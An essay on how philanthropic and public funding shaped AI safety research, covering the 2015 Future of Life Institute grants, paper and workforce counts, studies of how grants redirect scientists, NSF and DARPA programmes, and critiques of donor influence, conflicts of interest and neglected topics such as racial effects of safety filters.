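The 2015 round probably accounts for much of the growth in 2016. Farquhar assumed that its winners spent 37% of their money that year. That would be $2.4m of the $6.5m awarded, or 73% of the year's increase. This share measures the donors' effect only if the winners would otherwise have done no safety research, which Open Philanthropy doubted in some cases.

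The number of organisations also makes the change look larger than it was. At the end of 2016 Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had just joined. MIRI, with seven research fellows, still had the largest coherent research project. Strategy budgets grew by about 20% in a year when total spending doubled, so strategy's share fell by about two-fifths.

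Farquhar was describing a community, and a community's range of topics can change even if none of its researchers change what they study. Suppose a field has ten people who study mathematical logic, and ten machine learning researchers who have always studied robustness win safety grants and join them. Robustness is now half of the field's work, although all 20 people are doing what they did before. Much of the new technical agenda similarly grew out of existing research, such as Ng and Russell's work on inferring rewards and earlier work on safe learning. The donors' money clearly changed what "AI safety" included, but it is harder to tell how much it changed computer science.

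### Papers and people since 2017

Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reported an early attempt to measure the wider field. Researchers at Georgetown University, using a broad definition of safety that included bias, estimated that it made up about 2% of AI papers between 2017 and 2022, and that the yearly number of safety papers more than quadrupled over the period. Open Philanthropy, which thought safety was neglected, had given their parent centre more than $100m and so helped pay for the study.

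Newer counts show a much larger field. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that safety papers at a group of AI venues rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Papers on AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7% throughout. The general growth of AI research can't explain why safety's share rose 13-fold, because ethics benefited from the same growth and its share hardly changed.

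The starting point is some evidence against premise 5. By 2020 the 2015 grants had mostly ended and Open Philanthropy's programme was four years old, yet these venues accepted only 34 safety papers. Donors may have had little influence on mainstream research up to then, or their influence may have taken more than five years to appear. The count also misses work that some early safety researchers published on websites or in technical reports.

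A broader definition gives a flatter trend. *Brainrot* (2026) estimates that leading AI conferences had about 600 safety papers in 2022, or 9% of the total, and more than 2,000 in 2025, or 12%. Over the same period, papers on generative AI went from about 15% to 50%. Safety's share grew by a third while generative AI's more than tripled, which suggests that many researchers came to safety because of the new systems. The most common safety topic was "information hazards", such as models that reveal private data, which companies have commercial reasons to prevent regardless of what donors do.

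The number of people in the field has grown too. About 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025, while the number doing other kinds of safety work, such as policy, rose from about 100 to 500. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* also put the 2015 total at about 50, a figure its author later conceded was too high. The author had assumed that each organisation always had its present staff, and so had counted 30 safety researchers at DeepMind from the company's founding in 2010.

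The faster growth of policy work is consistent with donors having influenced it, because they moved towards policy after ChatGPT appeared. But ChatGPT also made governments, companies and students more interested in AI policy, so many of the same jobs might have existed without the donors.

### What else changed after 2014

Before-and-after comparisons are weak evidence here because so much else happened at the same time. Deep learning improved quickly, companies began to hire safety researchers, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Farquhar himself dated the field's rapid growth from that book. Any of these could have led people to the new questions without a grant.

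Company spending is also an imperfect measure of what would have happened without donations. Several important researchers whom donors had supported moved from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI, and OpenAI was itself a donor-funded non-profit at the time.

Looking at which research topics grew can help separate the effect of donor money from that of better AI systems. If better systems were mainly responsible, most of the growth should be in research on those systems, and people without donor money should take part. If donors were mainly responsible, growth should be strongest in subjects that nobody else would pay for. The papers published since 2020 mostly fit the first pattern. MIRI's work on agents that accept correction fits the second better, since it had neither customers nor an established place in university departments.

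Attention can also change a field without extra money. *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics* (2020) compared topics associated with prizes to other topics. The prizewinning topics grew unusually fast after the award, and both newcomers and leading scientists took them up in unexpectedly high numbers. Yet NIH funding for the two groups had been similar beforehand, and it stayed flat for the prizewinning topics afterwards. (The NIH, or National Institutes of Health, is the main American public funder of medical research.)

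The 2015 open letter may have worked similarly, by showing younger researchers that prominent people in AI took safety seriously. The comparison is loose, since a prize usually rewards successful research, while the letter recommended research that few people had done. Still, the comparison shows that growth after a funding announcement need not be caused by the funding.

### The price of a new direction

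Economists have measured how much funding it takes to move scientists to a different subject, though in medicine rather than AI. The most relevant study, Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), uses NIH records. Most NIH applicants choose their own subjects, but the agency sometimes sets money aside for calls for proposals on subjects it has chosen, much as the Future of Life Institute did in 2015. Myers studied how scientists' decisions to answer these calls depended on the money offered and on how close each call was to their earlier work.

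He measured closeness by comparing the text of a call with the text of a scientist's publications. For documents *a* and *b*, the similarity score adds up a product for every topic *j*:

Sim(*a*, *b*) = Σⱼ *w*(*j*, *a*) × *w*(*j*, *b*), where *w*(*j*, *x*) = λ(*j*, *x*) × √(1/*f*(*j*))

Here *f*(*j*) is how often topic *j* occurs across all documents, and λ(*j*, *x*) is larger when document *x* mentions it many times. Two documents therefore score highly if they repeatedly discuss the same rare topics. All else being equal, a shared topic found in one in 10,000 documents adds 100 times as much to the score as one found in one in 100.

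Myers then modelled each scientist as weighing the expected benefit of applying against the cost. The benefit depends on the money available, the number of likely competitors, and how well the call fits the scientist's earlier work. The cost also depends on that fit. Competitors matter because more money attracts more applicants, which lowers each applicant's chance of winning and offsets part of the added appeal.

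Myers found that moving a scientist by one standard deviation of similarity took a fourfold increase in expected funding, or an extra $1m a year according to the abstract of his working paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). One standard deviation is not a large change of subject. In his online appendix, Myers takes a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys and gives three possible next projects, all within virology and spaced one standard deviation apart: a test of a dengue vaccine in monkeys, a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, and a new way to monitor genetic changes in viruses.

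Familiarity also mattered much more than money in a simpler comparison. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to a funding call affected the decision to apply about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile did.

These results suggest that small grants do little to redirect established researchers. Suppose a computer scientist could ask the NSF for $500,000 for a familiar project, with a 20% chance of success, making the expected funding $100,000. If Myers's ratio applied, a donor would have to offer an expected $400,000 to move this person by one standard deviation. At the 2015 round's success rate of about 12%, that would require a grant of $3.3m. The round's average grant was $176,000, or about $21,000 in expectation.

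The computer scientist might still have applied, since the first stage required only a page or two, but would probably have proposed something close to existing work. This supports Open Philanthropy's worry about relabelling and makes the round's large number of applications even weaker evidence that researchers had changed direction.

However, evidence from medical research may overstate how much money it takes to get researchers to change topics. Myers notes that a single piece of laboratory equipment routinely costs more than $100,000, whereas a theorist can begin a new problem with a few books and some free time. Habits, skills and preferences also discourage researchers from switching, including theorists, but computer scientists may well switch for less money than virologists.

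The way the NIH chose its subjects could also affect the estimate. Staff told Myers that they often used calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency had no active grants. If the NIH offered more money for subjects that scientists disliked, money would look less effective than it was. AI safety was also unpopular before 2015, so the estimate might suit it better than one based on popular subjects would.

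These calls also show that public funders can respond to demands for neglected research. Members of the US Congress regularly ask the NIH to study particular diseases, partly because patients' groups lobby them, and those diseases often appear in later calls. A former director of the National Institute of Mental Health said that one purpose of calls was to open up "relatively neglected" fields. AI safety had no comparable lobby in 2014, when its supporters mainly turned to private donors.

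A fourfold increase is also much easier to provide for someone who starts with very little. A philosopher or independent researcher who expects $5,000 would need $20,000, which even a small donor can offer. Students cost even less to influence, because they haven't yet built a career on another subject. Donors who wanted to change which questions people studied probably got more for their money by paying for doctoral fellowships and training programmes than they would have by trying to persuade established professors to change subject.

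Dinerstein's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* quotes Myers as saying that lasting change would probably need "much larger, sustained levels of investments". The 2015 round was too small and short for that. Open Philanthropy's $330m by 2023 comes much closer, so Myers's results better support the claim that later donors changed the field than the claim that Musk's gift did.

### Winners and losing applicants

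A funding call may influence people who never receive money from it. *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) followed applicants to 21 calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research ran between 2011 and 2018. It matched them with similar scientists who had not applied, and measured how closely each person's publications resembled the text of the call before and after the call.

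Their method compares changes in similarity rather than levels. Suppose applicants' similarity to the call rises from 0.30 to 0.40, while that of comparable non-applicants rises from 0.30 to 0.34. The applicants' extra rise of 0.06 could be an effect of applying. If funded applicants moved further than rejected ones, the difference would suggest an additional effect of the money.

Mancuso and Broström found that applicants' research moved towards the call's topic more than non-applicants' did, but they found no statistically significant difference between winners and losers. Differences in how much people published did not explain the result. They suggest that writing a proposal can give scientists ideas and collaborators, and that people who lose may find other money or do a smaller version of the project.

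If the 2015 round worked the same way, donors changed research partly by asking for it, and comparing its winners with its losers would miss much of their influence. But losing applicants in Sweden had other funders to try, while people who wanted to study loss of control in 2015 had hardly any, so winning may have made a bigger difference to them. The Swedish applicants may also have already been moving towards the subjects of the calls. Matching can make that explanation less likely but not rule it out.

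Even real changes of direction may not last. As Mancuso and Broström recount, Myers found that winners of NIH calls at first published work very similar to what the agency had asked for, but the similarity declined within a few years. A list of projects funded in 2015 can't show whether the researchers were still working on safety in 2020.

Project descriptions can also mislead because applicants write them for funders. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared European Union and NIH projects with the papers they produced. Funding policy clearly changed the projects but had a more moderate effect on the papers. The summaries of the 37 grants therefore probably overstate how different the resulting research was.

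Donors may still have spent their money well. Myers also found that the extra cost of targeted calls might be more than offset, because more productive scientists answered them. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) recommends supporting people who already work on a subject, because researchers who leave familiar areas may produce less influential work. A donor who follows this advice will get more and perhaps better research on a question, but will not necessarily persuade new people to take it up. The advice was also hard to follow in 2015 for questions that almost nobody studied.

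### Public money follows

Donors may have had their largest effect indirectly, if their support made governments willing to pay. In *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Miles Brundage and Joanna Bryson called for public agencies to fund research on the safety, ethics and policy of AI, including ways to control advanced systems. They also wanted a larger share of American AI funding to go to civilian research rather than defence and intelligence.

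Brundage and Bryson thought the work should be part of technical projects wherever possible. The Human Genome Project had paid for separate research on ethical, legal and social questions, and many people believed that this research had influenced neither policy nor the science.

The NSF set up a programme close to this request seven years later. Its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20m over two years, subject to available funds, for research on systems that contain machine learning. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5m over four. Open Philanthropy contributed $5m. If that was part of the $20m, Open Philanthropy paid for a quarter of the programme and taxpayers paid for most of the rest.

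The call covered more than ordinary reliability. Its examples of undesirable behaviour included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which describes the paperclip factory well. It also invited methods for inspecting the internal logic of a trained model. Applicants had to define safety for their system in plain English and then in precise mathematical or empirical terms, and say how they would test it. The NSF ruled out research on defending systems against attackers and projects that only improved accuracy.

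The NSF then announced awards of $10.9m for 11 projects. Most dealt with robots, vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning with safety guarantees. Only two summaries were mainly about generative AI, one from Harvard on theoretical guarantees in the "near and long term" and one from UCLA and the University of Illinois on safety constraints for systems that generate sequences.

Nearly all of this would have fitted within the earlier research on safe learning that García and Fernández described in their 2015 survey. The NSF's review procedure helps explain why, because reviewers can most easily judge proposals in fields they know. The requirement for rigorous evidence also favoured systems that a team could already build and test. The partnership probably increased public funding for safety in the broad sense, but the awards are weak evidence that it brought new questions into computer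 science.

The last deadline for proposals was in January 2024, and the NSF has since archived the call. A donor that helps an agency begin a programme can't oblige the agency to fund the subject permanently.

### AI Forge

The next large American programme was for national security. In June 2026 DARPA and the NSF launched AI Forge with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce. DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), described important problems as "underexplored because they lack immediate commercial applications". Nelson and Arrow had given much the same reason for public funding of research.

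AI Forge has three subjects, with 15 research challenges between them.

- *Interpretability* means making a system's behaviour and decisions understandable to the people who use it.
- *Control* means making sure that systems do what their operators intend, and that people can limit or correct them if they don't.
- *Adversarial robustness* means keeping systems reliable when somebody deliberately attacks them.

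The grants are large for such short projects. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a letter from DARPA's programme manager, gave a range of $750,000 to $3m or more for up to a year. The first round capped grants at $1.5m, including overheads, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website. The programme separately gives researchers access to computing power and advanced models.

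| Programme | Size of grant | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | $176,000 on average | Up to 3 years |
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | About $1m on average | Up to 4 years |
| AI Forge, first round | Up to $1.5m | 1 year |

By Myers's measure, AI Forge has a much better chance of attracting established researchers than the 2015 round did, but its short projects may limit what those researchers do with the money. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered a nationally representative sample of American academics hypothetical grants with randomly chosen features. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, and both longer and larger grants made researchers less concerned with speed. A one-year grant with a demonstration at the end is likely to favour research that can produce something quickly.

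Each university can submit one five-page abstract on one challenge per round. A governing council invites some teams to present at a "pitch day" and then selects the winners. The principal investigator must be an American citizen or permanent resident and spend at least a fifth of their time on the project. GovSignals expects new calls about every six months, and DARPA plans to revise the challenges at the same interval.

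In late August 2026 GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects. In late October DARPA's *AI Forge* page still mentioned no awards. DARPA presented the nearly 130 responses to its request for information as proof of urgent national demand. These responses raise the same difficulty as the 300 applications in 2015, because a university has little reason to stay out when joining requires almost nothing. AI Forge has so far changed what universities say they could study, but it is too early to know what research they will do.

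### Donors or security interests

Security interests are the better-documented cause of AI Forge. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a DARPA-led programme on exactly these three subjects. In January 2026 the organisers held a workshop where eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies agreed on the challenges. DARPA's *AI Forge* report on those challenges justifies the work by military needs, such as systems that act faster than people can supervise.

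By 2026 the agencies were adopting AI agents, so a DARPA manager could easily say who needed research on control. That would have been hard in 2010. The agencies' need could have produced a programme like AI Forge even if no donor had ever funded safety research.

The case for donors is that they supported many of the people who worked out what to study, and paid for much of the early work on the technical framework that Russell had expected public agencies to want first. The report on AI Forge's challenges discusses agents whose learned goals diverge from what their operators want, and systems that should stop and ask for guidance. MIRI and other donor-funded groups were working on versions of these problems when few universities were.

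Donors probably deserve different amounts of credit for the three subjects. They deserve the least for adversarial robustness. Researchers studied attacks on spam filters and neural networks before 2015, DARPA had its own reasons to worry about fragile systems, and the NSF programme that Open Philanthropy supported excluded attackers. Interpretability has mixed origins. DARPA asked in 2010 for a camera that could explain its conclusions, and donors later paid for research on the inner workings of neural networks.

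Donors have the strongest claim to credit for research on control, because before 2015 the groups that studied how to control highly capable AI depended mainly on them. But the idea could have reached the government by several routes. Companies had hired researchers from donor-funded groups and then sent representatives to the workshop, and the Pentagon had required human judgement over autonomous weapons since 2012. Records of who proposed the three subjects for the Action Plan, and what they had been reading, would be much better evidence of donors' influence than the resemblance between DARPA's list and the donors' earlier ones.

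## Which questions donor funding left out

When donors pay for research on controlling AI, they choose not to spend that money on something else. Some critics think these choices have created new undone science, because rich donors now decide what to neglect.

1. A few donors provide most of the money for AI safety, and they share an outlook.
2. They fund the questions that fit this outlook.
3. Other questions that affected groups call important get little money.
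4. The donors' choices help to cause that shortage.

Critics often leave premise 4 unstated, but their conclusion depends on it. A donor who ignores a subject leaves it worse off only if the donor's other grants draw away researchers, attention or money that the subject would otherwise have had. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the distraction argument. Those who make it usually say that the subject losing out is AI ethics, the study of harms such as discrimination, surveillance and unaccountable decisions.

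Counts of papers give the distraction argument only limited support. At the ten conferences that *Whose Safety?* covers, ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, even as safety research boomed. But at the seven mainstream machine learning and language conferences, ethics' share of papers had fallen to 4.2% by 2025, while safety's had reached 6.4%. Some researchers may have switched from ethics to safety, or newcomers may have preferred safety.

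### A technical agenda

In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, published *AI safety on whose terms?*, an influential critique in *Science*. The article called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued for a "sociotechnical" one, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. Suppose a government office uses AI to assess benefit claims. A technical researcher might test whether the system follows its instructions, while a sociotechnical researcher would also ask whether staff dare to overrule it and whether claimants can appeal.

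Their abstract criticises companies for cutting the teams that dealt with current harms and mentions the £100m that Britain had just put into an AI taskforce, but it doesn't mention donors. Campos and Schiff extend the criticism to philanthropy, which they consider unusually focused on technical problems. They also suggest why donors' outlook matters so much. An environmental donor can measure water quality, but nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a grant prevented. Donors therefore have to judge grants by indirect signs, and their existing views about the risk influence which signs they trust.

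*Whose Safety?*, by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, provides some evidence of how technical the research is. Silva and Oduro used a language model to classify 69,290 papers by title and abstract, and counted only work on highly capable systems as safety research. They found a large difference between the two fields in methods and evidence.

| Share of papers that use | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
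| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| A model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Evidence from systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Researchers' training may explain part of this difference. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) draws on a survey and interviews with experts in AI safety and ethics, who generally agreed that research on people was valuable but underused. Those with technical backgrounds rated it less useful. A donor who relied on technical experts to review proposals would tend to fund technical work even without a strong preference for it.

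Conference papers are also a poor record of what donors pay for. Coefficient Giving has funded Redwood Research's work on control generously, yet Silva and Oduro found only two papers on control in six years, compared with 14 on scheming and deception, which also worry these donors. Donor-funded groups often publish on their own websites instead. The table is therefore good evidence of what conferences accept, but much weaker evidence of what donors chose.

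Donors can cite their own records to answer the charge that their funding was too narrow. When Open Philanthropy added money to the 2015 round, it hoped to "expand the range of approaches being taken" because nobody could yet tell which would matter. It was pleased that the winners differed from one another and from earlier safety researchers. This reply is convincing for 2015 but less convincing for the foundation's 2025 call, in which nearly every topic concerned language models.

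### Ideas, donors and a tight community

A second version of the criticism concerns donors' beliefs. Many donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the money available, and to longtermism, the view that people in the distant future should matter greatly in decisions made now. Gebru (2022) argued in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* that this ideology was driving the research agenda. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) similarly objects that talk of future catastrophe leads investors to support philosophers who study existential threats.

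Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres later developed the argument in a paper that Silva and Oduro summarise. They grouped seven overlapping ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They traced these ideologies' ideas about intelligence to the eugenics movement and linked them to the hope of building a superintelligent machine. On this account, the same beliefs lead people both to warn about such machines and to try to build them first.

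There is some evidence that these beliefs affect which harms people put first. Silva and Oduro quote a 2023 interview in which Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance. He replied that the other issues will stop mattering if humanity goes extinct. Anyone who applied this reasoning strictly would rarely fund research on surveillance. Yet his institute had funded work on jobs and autonomous weapons, so its choices were broader than the remark suggests.

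The history of the ideas is weaker evidence. Eugenicists also developed much of modern statistics, but that is little help in judging whether a particular statistical study is worth funding. To support premises 2 and 4, critics would need to show that donors turned down good proposals because of these beliefs.

According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues did an ethnographic study of the AI safety community, observing its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They described an "epistemic community" (a group with shared methods and ideas about what counts as knowledge) that relied heavily on trust and reputation. Its close networks and jargon helped it gain influence but risked making its members think alike.

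One possible result is the popularity of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest misguided and partly blamed Anthropic's leaders and the grant-makers associated with them, according to Transformer. Interpretability of all kinds was the largest topic in Silva and Oduro's sample, with 761 of the 2,182 safety papers. But researchers may also choose it because they can do it on a small model at a university, so its popularity doesn't show that donors caused it.

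### What the 83.1% figure counts

Commentators often cite Roytburg and Miller's finding that 83.1% of collaborations stay within either AI safety or AI ethics. The blog essay *Closing the Gap* uses it to argue that the division between researchers "maps almost perfectly onto a funding divide", but the figure measures collaborations, not funding.

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that contained at least one of 216 safety or ethics keywords and that a language model classified as relevant, which left 6,442. They then used the keywords to label each author as purely safety, purely ethics or mixed. After they dropped everyone with only one paper, 4,564 authors remained: 1,233 in safety, 1,003 in ethics and 2,328 mixed.

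They define the percentage as the share of co-author links that join two people in the same category. They also report 73.5% for safety alone and 68.2% for ethics alone. The overall figure is higher than both, but the three fit together exactly if one ignores links to mixed authors. For every 1,000 links within safety, the 73.5% implies about 361 links between safety and ethics, and the 68.2% then implies about 773 within ethics. So 1,773 of 2,134 links are within a field, which is 83.1%.

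The headline figure therefore seems to leave out every collaboration involving mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network and are the most likely to connect the two fields. The separation between purely safety and purely ethics authors is still real, since only about 51% of their links would have been within a field if they had linked up at random. The gap is smaller on another of the study's measures, with 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs within five co-author links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels.

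In *Closing the Gap*, Roytburg and Miller also removed the 100 best-connected authors and found that none of the paths then ran through the top 1% of bridging authors. The same was true in their randomised networks, and the top 5% still carried 81.8% of the paths. The paper wrongly reports this result as the connection between the fields dropping to zero without the top 1%.

The study contains no data on grants. People usually write papers with colleagues, students and others who share their interests, so two groups could be this separate even if one foundation funded both. The groups' research topics also overlap more than their authors do. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. Ethics researchers paid more attention to injustice and existing harms, and safety researchers to risks from future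 capabilities, but both groups worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

### Friends, housemates and shareholders

Coefficient Giving alone supplied most of the 2025 total in Manifund's list, which supports the premise that a few donors provide most of the money.

Personal ties may narrow the range of judgements further. In 2015 Open Philanthropy published an unusually detailed list of its staff's connections to the Future of Life Institute's grant round. Nick Beckstead, who took part in its decisions, was a friend and former colleague of Daniel Dewey, who helped to run the round. Beckstead was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, where five applicants had worked or held associate posts, and a trustee of another organisation on whose behalf two proposals were submitted. Two more proposals came from MIRI, whose former director now worked for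 GiveWell and whose current director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. One applicant was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy and a friend of several staff.

These ties concern only a small part of nearly 300 applications, and an outside panel recommended the winners. They were also hard to avoid because so few people knew the subject. A funder that excluded everyone with a friend in the field might have been left with reviewers who knew nothing about loss of control. Open Philanthropy believed that the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor the existing safety community. Its staff were not neutral judges of that, but they published the list, which gave outsiders a way to check.

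Open Philanthropy also noticed a conflict of interest in the institute's role. The institute was advising it on the proposals while asking it for money, and so had a reason to make the proposals look good. Any intermediary that helps a donor judge a funding round and also wants the donor to contribute has the same problem.

The field is much larger now, which makes close ties harder to excuse. Transformer reported in late 2025 that Paul Christiano, then head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. It also described friendships and relationships between people at funders, non-profits and AI companies, though its sources thought those involved generally handled these in good faith. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so even this criticism of the network depends partly on its money.

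Shares in AI companies are a different problem, because someone who owns them could lose money from research that the field needs. Coefficient Giving's policy on shares doesn't cover donors' personal investments, and a public list of these would help others judge the risk. Letting people without a stake decide on grants for research that might support stricter regulation or show a product to be unsafe would also help.

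Donors' own explanations deserve attention, but also some caution. The main defence of the OpenAI grant is that the company would have found the money elsewhere, an argument Campos and Schiff trace to Dustin Moskovitz. He may be right, but he supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money and so had an obvious interest in people believing it.

### Other people's money

Defenders of safety donors point out that other foundations fund research on present harms. In October 2025 ten of them, including the MacArthur and Ford foundations, announced Humanity AI, a $500m programme over five years, according to *Closing the Gap*. The essay describes this as about four times Open Philanthropy's annual spending on AI safety, but it compares a five-year total with one year's spending, and the programme's total spread evenly is $100m a year.

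| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity AI | $500m announced, for five years | $100m if spent evenly |
| Funders on Manifund's list | $566m | $1.85bn expected |

On these figures, Humanity AI's money for 2026 is about 5% of what the funders of safety work expect to give. The comparison is rough because Manifund's totals are somewhat inflated and Humanity AI is only one funder of research on AI's social effects. Universities and government agencies have long paid for such research too. Still, the gap is large enough that "other people fund it" is only a partial answer.

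These foundations have also neglected some questions. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) estimates that funders spend $350m to $600m a year on AI for developing countries, most of it through about a dozen institutions. As far as its authors know, none of these institutions requires independent evaluation as a condition of funding. They also think the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's $73.5m for 144 organisations pays for awareness of the problem instead of checks on whether the systems work. Donors can therefore underfund evaluation even when they care a great deal about people today.

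Some projects might appeal to neither group. *Closing the Gap* gives the example of a researcher who wants to use interpretability to study how language models represent race. Safety funders might find the aim unfamiliar, and Humanity AI's themes of democracy, education, culture, work and security don't include interpretability. The example is plausible but hypothetical. A few real proposals that both sides had turned down would be much better evidence.

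Donors can also argue that they are too small to blame for what the AI field studies. According to Transformer, training one leading model in 2025 cost hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. Coefficient Giving had given just over $205m since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI. This is a good argument against holding donors responsible for AI research as a whole, especially since Strauss and colleagues found that companies neglected several present harms too. It is weaker within safety research, where independent groups have few other funders.

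Even a perfectly fair donor would have to turn down most applicants. Critics therefore need evidence that the same kinds of questions repeatedly go unfunded because of how donors choose.

### Whose worries count

Feminist critics explain how questions could go unfunded without anyone rejecting a proposal. *Abstracted Away* (2026) starts from standpoint theory, which holds that people in marginalised positions can see things about power and knowledge that others miss. In it, researchers examine their own experience in technical AI communities and describe alienation, a feeling of being out of place when a community lacks the conditions people need to take part meaningfully in research. People who feel this way may leave before they apply for a grant, so even a complete archive of rejected proposals would not show what they wanted to study. The paper is not about donors, however, and these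 researchers' experience can't show how common the problem is.

Safiya Noble, who studies bias in search engines, has made a more direct charge. According to *Gender, Power and AI* (2026), a blog report of a panel discussion, she said that philanthropists were retreating from feminist research because it comes from the same tradition as criticism of philanthropy. This would be a clear case of donors producing undone science, since she identifies both the neglected research and a motive for neglecting it. Establishing it would require funding figures for feminist projects before and after the retreat.

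A large survey gives some idea of how other researchers rank the risks. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online to take part, and analysed 4,260 replies from mid-2024. Drawing partly on feminist sociology, they expected marginalised researchers to have different priorities. Almost all respondents agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups, but women agreed significantly more strongly.

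When O'Donovan and colleagues asked people for their single greatest worry, only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. This supports the claim that safety donors don't share most researchers' main concerns. But no worry dominated, and 4.0% named alignment and control, nearly as many as the 4.5% who named bias. A person's greatest worry is also a poor guide to where the next grant should go, because work on it may already be well funded.

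Not everyone outside the safety community wants donors to drop future risks. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), Loi, Müller and Spielkamp explain that AlgorithmWatch, a civil society group, also takes long-term dangers seriously. They object mainly to weak analysis and extreme positions. A November 2023 meeting at Stanford brought safety researchers together with people who work on fairness and accountability, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024).

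### Complaints from inside the field

People who share the donors' main concern also disagree about what the donors neglect. Some want more academic research. Transformer describes a community that trains its own researchers and often publishes on its own forums, without the outside criticism that peer review can provide. Specialists in language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability rediscovered existing methods because they rarely engaged with mainstream conferences.

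The usual reply is that universities are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even a fast conference takes about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Speed is a good reason to share results early, but not a reason to skip reviewing them afterwards. Donors have also funded university centres and doctoral students, so the complaint is about the balance between universities and other groups.

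Others think donors favour research over advocacy, such as campaigns for new laws. Luke Muehlhauser, the former MIRI director in the 2015 disclosure, later worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy. He replied in *lukeprog's quick takes* that most concrete progress, such as company safety policies and export controls on chips, had come from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years. He accepted that public argument might be necessary, but thought it was only a small part of the work. Either way, a missing campaign isn't undone science, though missing research on which laws would work could be. However, the number of people in policy jobs has grown faster than the number in technical ones.

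*Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, an essay based on a memo for a meeting of the movement's organisers, lists other neglected subjects, including the welfare of AI systems, AI persuasion and the concentration of power. Silva and Oduro's sample contains only one safety paper mainly about AI welfare. But people inside the movement are pointing out this gap to each other, and at least one large funder, Macroscopic, already supports such work. Work on these subjects looks more like a new priority than a demand that the donors' system has excluded.

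### A test case: safety methods and Black users

The four tests for undone science are easier to apply to a specific gap. Silva and Oduro identify a good candidate: research on how safety methods affect Black people. Companies use filters and further training to stop language models from producing abuse. Several studies have found that these methods can harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. For instance, a filter that treats ordinary phrases in that dialect as offensive may block harmless messages.

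*Outsiders named the gap.* The candidate passes this test. Silva belongs to Black in AI Safety & Ethics and Oduro works at the research institute Data & Society, neither of which controls the main safety budgets. Another paper in their sample, also written from outside the safety field, called for community-based safety work. Affected people may still disagree about the remedy, as breast cancer campaigners did. Some ethics researchers distrust technical safety work so much that they might not want its donors' money.

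The work was feasible because the methods existed. Researchers had published studies of toxicity filters by 2020, and the sample includes a 2025 study of alignment training.

Race was systematically absent from the safety papers. None of the 2,182 papers named Black communities in its abstract, and only eight mentioned race. However, this result comes partly from Silva and Oduro's definitions, because they told their language model to class most research on social bias as ethics. They acknowledge this and also checked the wording of abstracts in every class. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety.

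Research on the subject did exist outside safety, though its volume may have been low. Silva and Oduro found 77 ethics papers that named Black communities, or about 0.1% of all the papers. Similarly, researchers did work relevant to safe learning before 2015 under other names. If that earlier work weakens the claim that safety was undone, then by the same standard the ethics papers weaken the claim that this subject was undone.

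AI companies' safety policies may help to explain the low volume, because they mostly define severe risks in terms of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Of the policies Silva and Oduro discuss, only NVIDIA's and Cohere's covered discrimination. This suggests that companies contributed to the low volume at least as much as donors did.

The candidate easily passes the test of broad expected benefit. Better filters would help the many people who speak the dialect, and the same methods could reveal problems with other dialects and languages.

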